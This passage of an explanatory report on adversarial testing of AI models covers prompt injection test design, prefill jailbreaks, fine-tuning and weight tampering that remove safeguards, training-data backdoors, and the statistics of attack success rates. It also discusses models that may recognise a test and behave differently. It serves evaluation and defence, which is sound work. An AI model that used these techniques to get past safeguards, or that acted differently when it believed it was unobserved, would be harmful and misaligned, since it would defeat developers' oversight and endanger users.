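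The main argument for simple environments is that other people can repeat the test. Real websites and mailboxes change, so a second team can't tell whether a different result comes from the model or its surroundings. Dziemian and colleagues found that even in fixed scenarios, an attack often failed when they reran it on the same model. Realistic tests also take more skill to build. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that setting up agent tests now takes much more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did, so fewer people are able and willing to do it.

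Testing a live system is the most realistic option and the hardest to repeat. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) discusses an email-reading assistant that withstood 6,000 attack attempts, and warns that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through. The result is also specific to one assistant with one set of tools.

Fixed, simple test environments are better for buyers comparing models, provided the attacks are current. A developer who wants to claim that a particular product is secure needs to test a close copy of it, with the same tools and defences.

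### What a report should state

Two tests of the same model can differ in at least five ways that affect the result.

| What varies | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Entry points | Which material carried the planted instruction: web pages, emails, files, tool descriptions or memory |
| Tools and permissions | What the agent could do, and which actions needed the user's approval |
| Attacker's goals | Each goal, with its own success rate |
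| Tries allowed | How many times the attacker could try, and whether they saw the result and could revise the attack |
| Defences | Which filters, monitors and approval steps were on |

Tool descriptions and memory are easy to overlook. An agent may read a tool's description before starting any task. If an outside company supplies the tool, an attacker who controls the description can use it to give the agent instructions. An instruction saved in an agent's memory could take effect days later, in a session where the agent reads nothing suspicious. The security company Reco tests memory separately from user messages and tool output.

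Permissions affect how much harm an attack can do. An assistant that can only draft emails can't send a private message to an attacker unless the user presses "send". The same model could fail the same test if it had permission to send emails itself, so a customer can't use a score for the model alone to judge how safe their own set-up is.

Testers can learn which of these conditions matters most by changing one at a time, as *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) does in its study of 14 models. Results can differ widely between conditions. According to Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported, no attack succeeded in 200 tries in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 78.6 per cent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th try without extra safeguards, and 57.1 per cent with them.

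Leaving defences off makes sense when comparing models. Dziemian and colleagues asked developers to turn off their filters for this reason, so their attack success rates apply to the models rather than the finished products. In the October 2026 contest, participants attacked what Gray Swan's chief executive called guardrailed versions of the models. If those guardrails included external filters, a lower success rate in the newer contest wouldn't show that the models themselves had improved.

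## How are attackers who can change the model tested, and which other classes need their own methods?

The attackers in the jailbreak and prompt injection tests could write text for a model to read but could not change the model itself. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters or retrain it until it stops refusing, so a low success rate for prompts is little evidence of how well the model would resist that attacker.

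The Chinese developer Z.ai can protect the version of its open-weight model GLM-5.2 that it hosts, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that those protections don't apply when someone runs the weights on their own hardware. Z.ai also cannot recall or patch those copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month.

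Between a chat window and a full copy of the weights there are intermediate levels of access, and each calls for a different test.

| Access | What the attacker can do | What testers need to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Messages only | Write prompts | How often jailbreaks work within a stated budget |
| Developer interface | Also write the model's standing instructions and, with some providers, the start of its answer | How often attacks work with each extra control |
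| Fine-tuning service | Also have the provider retrain a private copy on chosen examples | Whether harmful training gets past the provider's checks, and what the retrained model then does |
| Weights | Remove filters and change any part of the model | What the model can do once its safeguards are gone |

### Writing the start of the answer

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, basing each piece on the text before it. Safety training often teaches a model to begin its answer to a harmful request with a refusal. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the answer and the model continues from there. Anyone who has the model's weights can do this, and several providers also allow prefilling through their APIs.

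In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models for FAR.AI. They used 179 harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tried each with five versions of 23 kinds of prefilled opening, making 115 attempts per request. As a baseline, they also sent each request 115 times with no prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83 per cent of the requests in that baseline, so most of its failures under attack could be produced without a prefill.

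Among six recent large models, the best single kind of opening worked on about 32 per cent of requests for Qwen3-Next Thinking and on at least 74 per cent for each of the other five. An attacker who could try all 23 kinds succeeded on 75 per cent of requests for Qwen3-Next Thinking and on nearly all of them for the others. An attempt counted as a success only if two automated judges both found the response harmful. Harmful material in the model's reasoning counted even if a refusal followed, which is sensible because an attacker running the weights can read the reasoning.

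The gpt-oss results show why testers should also measure what an attack does to the model's abilities. Prefilling the larger gpt-oss model's reasoning worked on only 25 per cent of requests. Skipping the reasoning stage raised the figure to at least 99 per cent, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the prefill. A prefill written for gpt-oss worked on 92.2 per cent of requests and lowered the score by only 4.8 points. Testers who had tried only generic prefills would have concluded that an attacker must give up much of the model's reasoning ability. However, most of the harmful requests were general questions, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct.

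FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared attacks that need different levels of access. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report that the model blocked every harmful request they put to it directly. They then tried three attacks:

| Attack | Access needed | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model | User's message | About 15 minutes | 100% |
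| False claim of authority | User's message and standing instructions | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefill | Both of these and the start of the answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The attack that needed the least access and time did best. All three attacks ran through DeepSeek's own service. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so an attacker would have had no reason to retrain the model. The downloadable weights still matter afterwards, because DeepSeek could block the public jailbreak on its own service but not in copies people have already downloaded.

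### Testing the worst case by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. A developer who tests whether fine-tuning can remove refusals will almost certainly find that it can, so it is more useful to test what the model can do afterwards and whether that goes beyond what attackers could already get elsewhere.

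Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make the model by training it further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, which assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and perhaps millions of dollars of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, using specialist data and web browsing, and in cybersecurity, using 264 hacking puzzles. They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

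They compared the result with three other open-weight models and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse. For cybersecurity they used the ordinary o3, which rarely refused. The comparison with open-weight models shows what the release would add to the models anyone could already download, and the comparison with o3 shows how close it came to the best closed models.

On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. Readers could not have learned from the first score alone what an attacker who can fine-tune the model could do. On OpenAI's other biology tests the gains were smaller, and the fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point above o3 on one of these tests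 and below it on the rest. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with browsing.

Fine-tuning barely helped in cybersecurity because there were no refusals for it to remove, and browsing helped the original model make progress only 4 per cent of the time. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored zero in simulated networks, so that test could not be used to compare them.

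According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" capability threshold in either area. This is stronger evidence than a refusal rate, because the simulated attacker had OpenAI's own training methods. It still doesn't show the most an attacker could achieve, since Wallace and colleagues say their training sets were small and their tools simple. They also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them. That error favours caution, but they acknowledge that if each release is accepted for being only slightly more dangerous than the last, the total increase in risk can become unacceptable.

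Casper and colleagues know of no frontier open-weight model, other than OpenAI's, whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before its weights were due to be released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber work. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best US models with their safeguards off. Refusals therefore didn't lower its score, but the testers used the model as Moonshot supplied it, so the result doesn't show what a determined attacker could do after modifying it.

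### Tampering as a stricter test

Fine-tuning is one form of model tampering, which is any change to a model's weights or to its internal signals as it runs. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that testers should also tamper with closed models, to test them against stronger attacks than they are expected to face.

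Researchers attacked 65 versions of a small Llama 3 model that had been trained to "unlearn" biology knowledge useful for weapons. They used five prompt-based methods and six kinds of tampering with the model itself, and measured how many questions about that knowledge each version answered correctly. The original model scored 70 per cent, and one of the best unlearning methods cut this to 26 per cent, about the level of guessing. The strongest prompt attack raised the score only to 28 per cent, so a tester limited to prompts would have thought the knowledge was gone, but tampering raised it to 66 per cent.

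Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions, using no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples. It also matched or beat a separate set of attacks, which the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team, on 60 versions. Tampering can therefore give a cautious estimate of what undiscovered prompts might extract from a closed model. But the evidence comes from versions of a single small model, and the secret attacks did better than fine-tuning on five of them, so the estimate isn't a guaranteed upper limit.

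One unlearning method, TAR, mostly withstood fine-tuning, but its models struggled to write fluently. Attacks can damage a model in the same way, so Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10 per cent of its score on a general knowledge test. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models and tried 40 settings for each pairing. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model, including five with added defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

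The search through settings matters for the same reason that adaptive attacks matter in jailbreak tests. Casper and colleagues note that inventors of tamper-resistant training often report that it survives thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers usually break it within several hundred. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) proposes measuring safety and ability throughout fine-tuning, which can show whether and how soon a safeguard fails.

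Removing dangerous material before training looks more promising. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning the subject than safeguards added later. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss and found no substantial effect, so the benefit probably depends on how thorough the filtering is. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of extra training steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost only tens of dollars. A report should therefore give the time and money an attack requires as well as the number of steps.

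### Fine-tuning services

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model without handing over its weights. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a private copy on them, and the customer uses that copy through the company's service. FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (2025) found that fine-tuning this way could remove the safeguards from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were at the time the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune.

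A company that fine-tunes its model for customers can inspect the training examples, refuse the job or switch off the finished copy, which a developer that releases the weights can't do. Testers have to attack those checks as well as the model. They can submit training sets that range from openly harmful to apparently innocent, and record how many the company accepts and how harmful the resulting models are. They should also submit ordinary customers' data to see how many harmless jobs the company rejects.

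*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an automated auditor that reads the training set, questions the model before and after training, and predicts whether the customer had malicious aims. Comparing the two versions matters because a customer can train a model to exchange harmful questions and answers in code, which a simple filter would not recognize as harmful.

### Classes that jailbreak tests do not reach

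Several other classes of attack have different aims from jailbreaks, so they need their own methods and measures.

| Attack class | Question | Suitable method | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data and backdoors | Can an outsider plant hidden behaviour that survives training? | Train one model on poisoned data and another on clean data | How often the trigger produces the behaviour, compared with both models' behaviour without it |
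| Extraction of private data | Can a user recover text that should stay private? | Plant invented secrets, then try to extract them | Share of secrets recovered, compared with secrets never planted |
| Extraction of the model | Can an outsider copy the model or its abilities? | Train a copy on the model's answers, or reconstruct hidden parts | How close the copy comes for a given cost |
| Service disruption | Can a cheap request use up a lot of computing? | Compare attack prompts with ordinary prompts of the same length | Output per unit of input, plus cost and delay |
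| Images and audio | Do protections hold outside text? | Send the same request as text, image and speech | Difference in success rates, for material the model can read |

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested an attacker whose only means of attack is publishing documents that end up in a model's training data. They trained three small models from scratch with 0.1 per cent poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The trigger, an ordinary-looking file path, made the largest model issue the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 per cent of prompts, compared with 13.1 per cent for the smallest. Models trained only on clean data never issued the command.

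The poisoned and clean versions of the largest model scored 58.5 and 58.3 per cent on general ability tests, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor. Hu and colleagues could find it because they knew the trigger. A developer can repeat their experiment to learn whether its training process is vulnerable, but not whether someone has already planted a backdoor in a finished model. Reports also need to give the amount of poison as a number of documents, because a percentage would make larger models look harder to poison than they are. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that almost the same number of poisoned documents worked on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on 20 times more clean data.

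Recent public results on private data are limited. Ubicloud, a cloud computing company, gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 100 for resisting jailbreaks and 80.5 for protecting data. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 93.5 and 62.2. One of the two data-protection tests had only 25 prompts, and the relative difficulty of the jailbreak and data-protection tests is unknown. The results support testing data protection separately, but they aren't a sound basis for ranking models.

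Attackers can steal a model without breaking into a server. An outsider can train a new model on the answers of an existing one, which researchers call distillation. If a developer releases most of a model but keeps some layers on its own servers, attackers may also try to reconstruct the missing layers. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily do this for small portions of small models, but nobody yet knows how much harder it becomes as the model or the hidden part gets larger. Evaluators of a large model therefore can't assume that results from small ones apply.

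For service disruption, *ReasoningBomb* (2026) describes prompts that make a model reason at great length for no purpose. In tests on ten models, prompts averaging 181 tokens (pieces of words) produced about 18,759 tokens of output, an amplification of 104 times. Another method produced even more output on two of the models, but its amplification was lower because it needed prompts of 1,355 tokens. Total output matters more for the provider's computing bill, while amplification shows how little the attacker has to send. Both figures could fall sharply if the provider caps the length of answers, so the test should include the real caps.

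Iyer and colleagues found 126 attacks under a single leaf of their taxonomy, small alterations to images, so a report should name the ones its testers tried. Audio attacks are less explored, and none of the papers they surveyed mentioned hiding a message in sound. As with weak agents, testers have to check that the model understood the image or recording.

### When is "not applicable" a fair entry?

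Whether an attack is possible often depends on access, so a "not applicable" entry should specify what access every attacker in the threat model lacks and what change would require reassessing the attack.

"No weights released" is a fair reason to leave out fine-tuning by ordinary users of a closed model, unless the company sells a fine-tuning service, but it doesn't cover attackers who steal the weights. A developer may leave protecting the weights to its security team, but its safety claim then depends on that protection, and the developer should say so in the report. If the threat model includes a state or criminal group that might steal the weights, the entry should be "not tested".

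Assuming that a model has no tools is reasonable for a chat product that can only write text, but not when another company connects the same model to a search engine or an email account. Tools can also undo a safeguard that worked without them. Casper and colleagues describe a model that knew little about biological threats because its developers had filtered its training data, yet could answer questions about them when given a document containing the answers. For open weights, it is never safe to assume the model has no tools, because anyone can add them and the developer can't take the model back.

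The coverage table for the email assistant correctly marked "changing the model itself" as not applicable, because the stated threat model only allowed the attacker to send email. But most outsiders who can send an email can also publish a web page, which is all Hu and colleagues' attacker needed to do. If the developer of the assistant's model trains on public web text and the threat model includes outsiders who can publish web pages, the entry must change to "not tested".

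## What do success rates, costs and failed attacks prove?

The most common result in an adversarial evaluation report is the attack success rate. Reports use that name for several different quantities, so a model that scores 2 per cent in one report may be less secure than a model that scores 10 per cent in another.

### What an attack success rate counts

Suppose testers have n goals, such as harmful requests they want a model to answer, and try each one k times. A judge marks every try as a success or a failure. The rate per try is the number of successful tries divided by n × k. The rate per goal is the number of goals achieved at least once divided by n. The rate per goal is never lower than the rate per try, and extra tries can raise it but never lower it.

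Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives both rates for tests with Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. In coding tasks, Shade's prompt injections succeeded in 9.26 per cent of attempts, but it broke 31 of the 40 scenarios (78 per cent) at least once. Either percentage is an accurate success rate for the same test.

Measuring attack success per scenario instead of per attempt can reverse a ranking of models. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its screen. It succeeded twice against Fable 5.1, in two scenarios, and five times against Claude Opus 5, all in one scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore resisted attacks better than Opus 5 per attempt but worse per scenario, although these numbers are too small to show which model is more secure.

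Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a medical trial estimates the rate for a wider group of patients. Three things define that probability: a rule for what counts as success, the range of goals an attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access and resources. Two success rates are comparable if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each test measures its own probability accurately.

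Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak method succeeded 89 per cent of the time against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31 per cent for another method, GCG. Their method varies the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. For each harmful request, they collected 392 answers and scored the one most likely to be harmful, but they scored only one answer for GCG. If each answer had a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, 392 answers would include at least one harmful answer 98 per cent of the time. The gap between 89 and 31 per cent therefore doesn't show which method is better.

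Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment. When they took one answer per request, the success rate was about 20 per cent for most randomness settings. When they took 49 answers per request and counted the request as a success if any answer succeeded, the rate rose as they made the model's choices more random. They also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each, to a small Llama 2 model at a very random setting. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88 per cent on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who scores a new jailbreak by its best result in many tries should show that it beats repeating the plain request.

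Success rates also depend on which requests are tested. That earlier study counted answers to 160 "harmful" prompts, including one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the study's ten prompts about political activities would clearly lead a model to break OpenAI's policy. Answering the other nine raises the attack success rate recorded for a model without making the model less safe.

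Changes to a test can also look like changes to a model. Schneier on Security quoted July 2026 results in which attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 tries 2.0 per cent of the time. Anthropic's September card gives 4.8 per cent for the same model on the same benchmark. The later test had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and ran with filters that pass some requests to an older model. Fable 5.1's score of 1.0 per cent comes from the September test, so the fair comparison is with Opus 5's 4.8 per cent.

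Settings can cause larger errors. Gray Swan found that tests labelled "without thinking" in earlier Anthropic cards had let the models reason before answering, because a default had changed. In the corrected computer-use test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.57 per cent of the time without reasoning and 0.18 per cent with it.

Chouldechova and colleagues use case studies from well-cited papers, which show that these faults occur but not how common they are. The faults matter less when testers run the same attacks on several models, with the same number of tries and a judge that is equally accurate for each. The researchers do not apply their criticism to red teaming that only looks for examples of failure.

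### What happens when attackers try again

If every try has the same probability p of success, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Under these assumptions, even a small success rate per try gives a high chance of success over many tries. At 4.7 per cent per try, the chance of at least one success is 38 per cent within 10 tries and 99 per cent within 100.

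We can check those predictions against Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports results after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on Gray Swan's ART benchmark. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from The Decoder, gives the figures. The September 2026 card has similar series for newer models, but on a different benchmark and for at most 15 attempts.

| Model | Reported rate for one try | Number of tries | Rate the formula predicts | Rate reported |
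|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |

The predictions are too high because some scenarios are much harder to break than others, so further tries add little once attackers have broken the easy ones. If each try had a 7.5 per cent chance of success in 63 per cent of the scenarios and no chance in the rest, the average would be 4.7 per cent per try. Attackers would have broken 34 per cent of the scenarios after 10 tries and 63 per cent after 100. These figures almost exactly match the series for Opus 4.5.

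The close match doesn't prove that 37 per cent of the scenarios were safe. If each try at a scenario had a one in 10,000 chance of success, all 100 tries would almost always fail. Other mixtures of easy and hard scenarios could produce similar figures, and so could attacks that fail together because they resemble one another.

When scenarios differ, the formula overestimates how well an attacker can do by repeating attacks of the same quality. It can also underestimate an attacker who learns from each failure. Testers should therefore measure the rate at the number of tries a real attacker could make. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single prompt injection score, which is not enough to work out how well the model would resist ten tries.

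Some attackers can make a very large number of tries. Anthropic points out that someone can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. If each email has a 0.1 per cent chance of working, the attack will claim one victim on average, whether or not the tries are independent.

### What zero successes show

When every attack fails, testers can still calculate how high the true success rate might be. If the rate is p, the chance that n independent tries all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives p close to 3/n, the upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is about 3 per cent after 100 failures and about 0.3 per cent after 1,000.

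FAR.AI drew 1,000 random combinations from its toolkit of jailbreak techniques and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. That result is still compatible with about 0.3 per cent of combinations working, or about 300,000 universal jailbreaks in a toolkit that allows more than 100 million combinations. This figure is rough because the testers spread their draws evenly over 23 core strategies and some combinations were more likely to come up than others. It also covers only jailbreaks that FAR.AI's judge would have recognised.

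The limit doesn't cover attacks outside the toolkit, such as the adaptive methods that Timm and colleagues left out. The test would have given the same result even if half of all adaptive attacks worked, and a larger sample from the same toolkit wouldn't change that.

Even within the toolkit, the 0.3 per cent limit applies only to attackers who choose techniques at random. Against Grok 4.5, an expert's combinations of the same techniques were universal jailbreaks about 12 times as often as random combinations. An expert could likewise succeed far more than 0.3 per cent of the time against a model that withstood the random draws.

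The rule of three also assumes independent tries, and readers need to check which system the attacks reached. Gray Swan ran a stronger version of Shade against Fable 5.1 in coding tasks. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. The rule would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.1 per cent, but the attacks came from only 40 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 2,826 independent tests. Anthropic's cyber filter had also let these requests through, while sending about 64 per cent of all requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, where all the successful attacks occurred. The overall success rate was 56.87 per cent, or 12.80 per cent with Anthropic's injection detectors switched on. Customers use the whole system, so the zero for Fable 5.1 alone understates their risk.

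### Time, money and computation

Because a patient attacker can eventually break most systems, many testers prefer to report how much effort a break takes.

Time is the natural measure of human experts' effort, but Davies of the UK AI Security Institute calls it "a pretty rough metric". His team needed 10 minutes to break one model and over 7 hours to break a later one. The 10 minutes exclude the work of inventing the attack, because the team used a public one it already knew. Davies also says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress, so an hour of its time may achieve more each year. A report that gives hours should therefore also include the number of people, their skill level and the attacks they had at the start.

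Automated attacks can be compared by their cost in dollars, but that cost depends on how the attacker searches. Timm and colleagues' estimate of $206 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain assumes that the attacker first checks each random combination on 8 requests, as the testers did, and runs a full test of about 100 requests only on combinations that pass. An attacker who ran the full test on every combination would pay $954 to break the same model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two figures are $581 and about $6,200. The models' order by cost was the same under every setting the researchers tried.

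Timm and colleagues give the same estimate, over $14,200, for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and, in biology, Grok 4.5. They derive it from the rule of three, so a larger test that also found nothing would have given a higher estimate for the same models. The estimate is better read as an average than as a minimum. If 0.3 per cent of combinations work, a random search needs about 333 draws on average to find one, but it has a 10 per cent chance of finding one within the first 35.

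These estimates count only what the attacker pays the developer to use the model, not wages or the cost of building the toolkit. A developer that doubled its prices would therefore double the estimated cost of jailbreaking its model without making it any more secure.

Measuring computation avoids the problem with prices. Testers can measure the number of queries an attack makes, the amount of text it processes or the processor time it uses. They can then plot the success rate against computation to get a risk-compute curve. A reader worried about a small criminal group can look at one point on the curve, and a reader worried about a government can look much further along. The series for Opus 4.5 is a crude version of this curve that uses the number of tries instead of computation. A curve is more useful than a single rate because one model may be better at resisting attacks that use little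 computation, while another may be better at resisting those that use a lot.

Computation is a poor measure of the human ingenuity behind an attack. An expert may think for a week and then break a model with one short message, and anyone who copies that message needs almost no computation.

### Three definitions of "universal jailbreak"

Effort figures also depend on what the attacker has to achieve. FAR.AI, the UK institute and Anthropic set different requirements for a "universal jailbreak". Anthropic's definition in the table comes from a contest it ran to test its Constitutional Classifiers, a set of input and output filters it described in February 2025.

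| Tester | What counts as universal | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | One attack that works across the harmful requests in at least one domain | 75 per cent of 72 requests |
| UK AI Security Institute | A recipe for consistently getting harmful, accurate information, which lets a user carry out a process that takes many interactions | None stated in Davies's talk |
| Anthropic's contest | One jailbreak that gets detailed answers to every forbidden question on a list | All ten questions |

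A jailbreak that works on 90 per cent of requests, independently and with one try at each, would almost certainly meet FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak. It would have only a 35 per cent chance of getting answers to all ten of Anthropic's questions. "No universal jailbreak found" is therefore a stronger claim under FAR.AI's threshold than under Anthropic's, if the testers worked equally hard.

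The UK institute's definition is also stricter in that it requires the information to be accurate. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Some of their universal jailbreaks might not meet the institute's definition if the answers contained serious mistakes.

FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal even if it works in only one domain. Most of the jailbreaks that random search found did not work in several domains, so "universal" doesn't mean that an attacker could use the same prompt for chemistry and hacking. To compare two claims about universal jailbreaks, readers need each claim's list of domains, number of requests and threshold.

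### How judge errors change the rate

A judge can miss a harmful answer or wrongly flag a harmless one. If it catches a share c of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, and the true success rate is a, the rate it reports will on average be:

c × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable models can get different scores. Suppose each model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are harmful. The judge correctly flags 38 of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 8 harmless ones, for a reported rate of 46 per cent. It correctly flags 45 of the second model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 15 harmless ones, for a reported rate of 60 per cent. The judge classifies 80 of the 100 answers correctly in both cases, so comparing its overall accuracy on the two models would not reveal the problem.

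Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose judges often mistook one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Some attacks can also cause judging errors. They add strings of nonsense to a request, which may lead a model to produce confused text that a judge wrongly counts as a success.

Wrong flags matter most when attacks rarely succeed. FAR.AI's judge caught 76.4 per cent of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of unsuccessful ones. If 100 of 10,000 answers were harmful, such a judge would catch about 76 of them and wrongly flag about 228 others. The reported success rate would be 3 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and three quarters of the reported successes would be mistakes. If 6,000 of the answers were harmful, the reported rate would be 47 per cent instead of 60. FAR.AI counts an attack only if it succeeds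 on three quarters of the requests, which protects its results from occasional wrong flags. A report that counts every harmful answer lacks this protection, so people should check the answers its judge flags.

Misses are a bigger problem for FAR.AI, especially in biology, where its judge missed 33 per cent of successful jailbreaks, compared with 11 per cent in cyber. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67 per cent on average, below the 75 per cent threshold. This weakens FAR.AI's finding that random search produced no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models. The misses probably don't fully explain that result, because the same procedure recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks when the expert-guided attacks were run on an older model, Grok 4.3. The 33 per cent figure is also based on only 60 answers.

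Testers who know the judge's error rates can correct for them by subtracting f from the reported rate and dividing the result by c − f. In the example with a reported rate of 3 per cent, this brings the estimate back to about 1 per cent. The correction works only if the error rates apply to the model and attack being tested, so Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to report the judge's performance separately for each model and attack.

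### Averages across attack classes

An overall attack success rate can rank two models wrongly even when every individual result is correct. Suppose testers attack one assistant with 100 emails, of which 1 succeeds, and 900 documents, of which 180 succeed. They attack a second assistant with 900 emails, of which 18 succeed, and 100 documents, of which 30 succeed. The first assistant is more resistant to both emails (1 per cent succeed, compared with 2 per cent) and documents (20 per cent, compared with 30 per cent). But its overall rate is 18.1 per cent, compared with 4.8 per cent for the second, because it was tested with far more documents, which succeed more often than emails. Public contests can easily produce this result, since participants choose which attacks to try.

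Using a fixed mix of attacks makes the ranking fair, but the average can still hide a weak spot. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers given 15 tries had an overall success rate of 1.0 per cent against Fable 5.1. The rate was 4.1 per cent when the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.3 per cent in coding and zero when it used other tools. An attacker who can choose the route will choose the weakest one, so customers need the rate for each route they are exposed to.

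The weakest area can also change with the attack method. Computer use was Fable 5.1's weakest area on the benchmark, which uses a fixed set of attacks. Shade, which adapts its attacks, succeeded in 9.26 per cent of its coding attempts and 0.07 per cent of its computer-use attempts. These results show that a developer shouldn't choose which area to defend based on one method. They don't prove that coding is weaker than computer use, because most of the coding requests went to Opus 4.8 and Gray Swan used different scenarios for the two areas.

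### Models that recognise a test

A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. It could refuse a request that it would answer in normal use, which would make the success rate too low. It could also treat the victim as fictional and comply, which would make the rate too high.

Anthropic looked for signs of this in Claude Opus 4.5. In about 1,800 simulated investigations of its behaviour, the model mentioned that it might be being tested in fewer than 10 per cent, mostly when the situation was unusual or unrealistic. The researchers also examined the model's internal workings and concluded that it would have behaved only slightly worse if it had been much less aware of being tested. Most of these investigations covered misbehaviour in general, so the results may not apply to jailbreaks and prompt injections.

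Testers can at least calculate how much the model's recognition of a test could affect the success rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the model mentions a test during 100 of the failures. Leaving out those 100 raises the success rate from 2 to 2.2 per cent. If all 100 would have succeeded in normal use, the true rate is 12 per cent. Readers can work out this range if the report gives the number of such cases.

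The range is too narrow if the model recognises some tests without mentioning them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. More realistic tests should reduce the problem, since Opus 4.5 suggested it was being tested mostly when the tests were unrealistic.

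## What do laws and reporting standards require?

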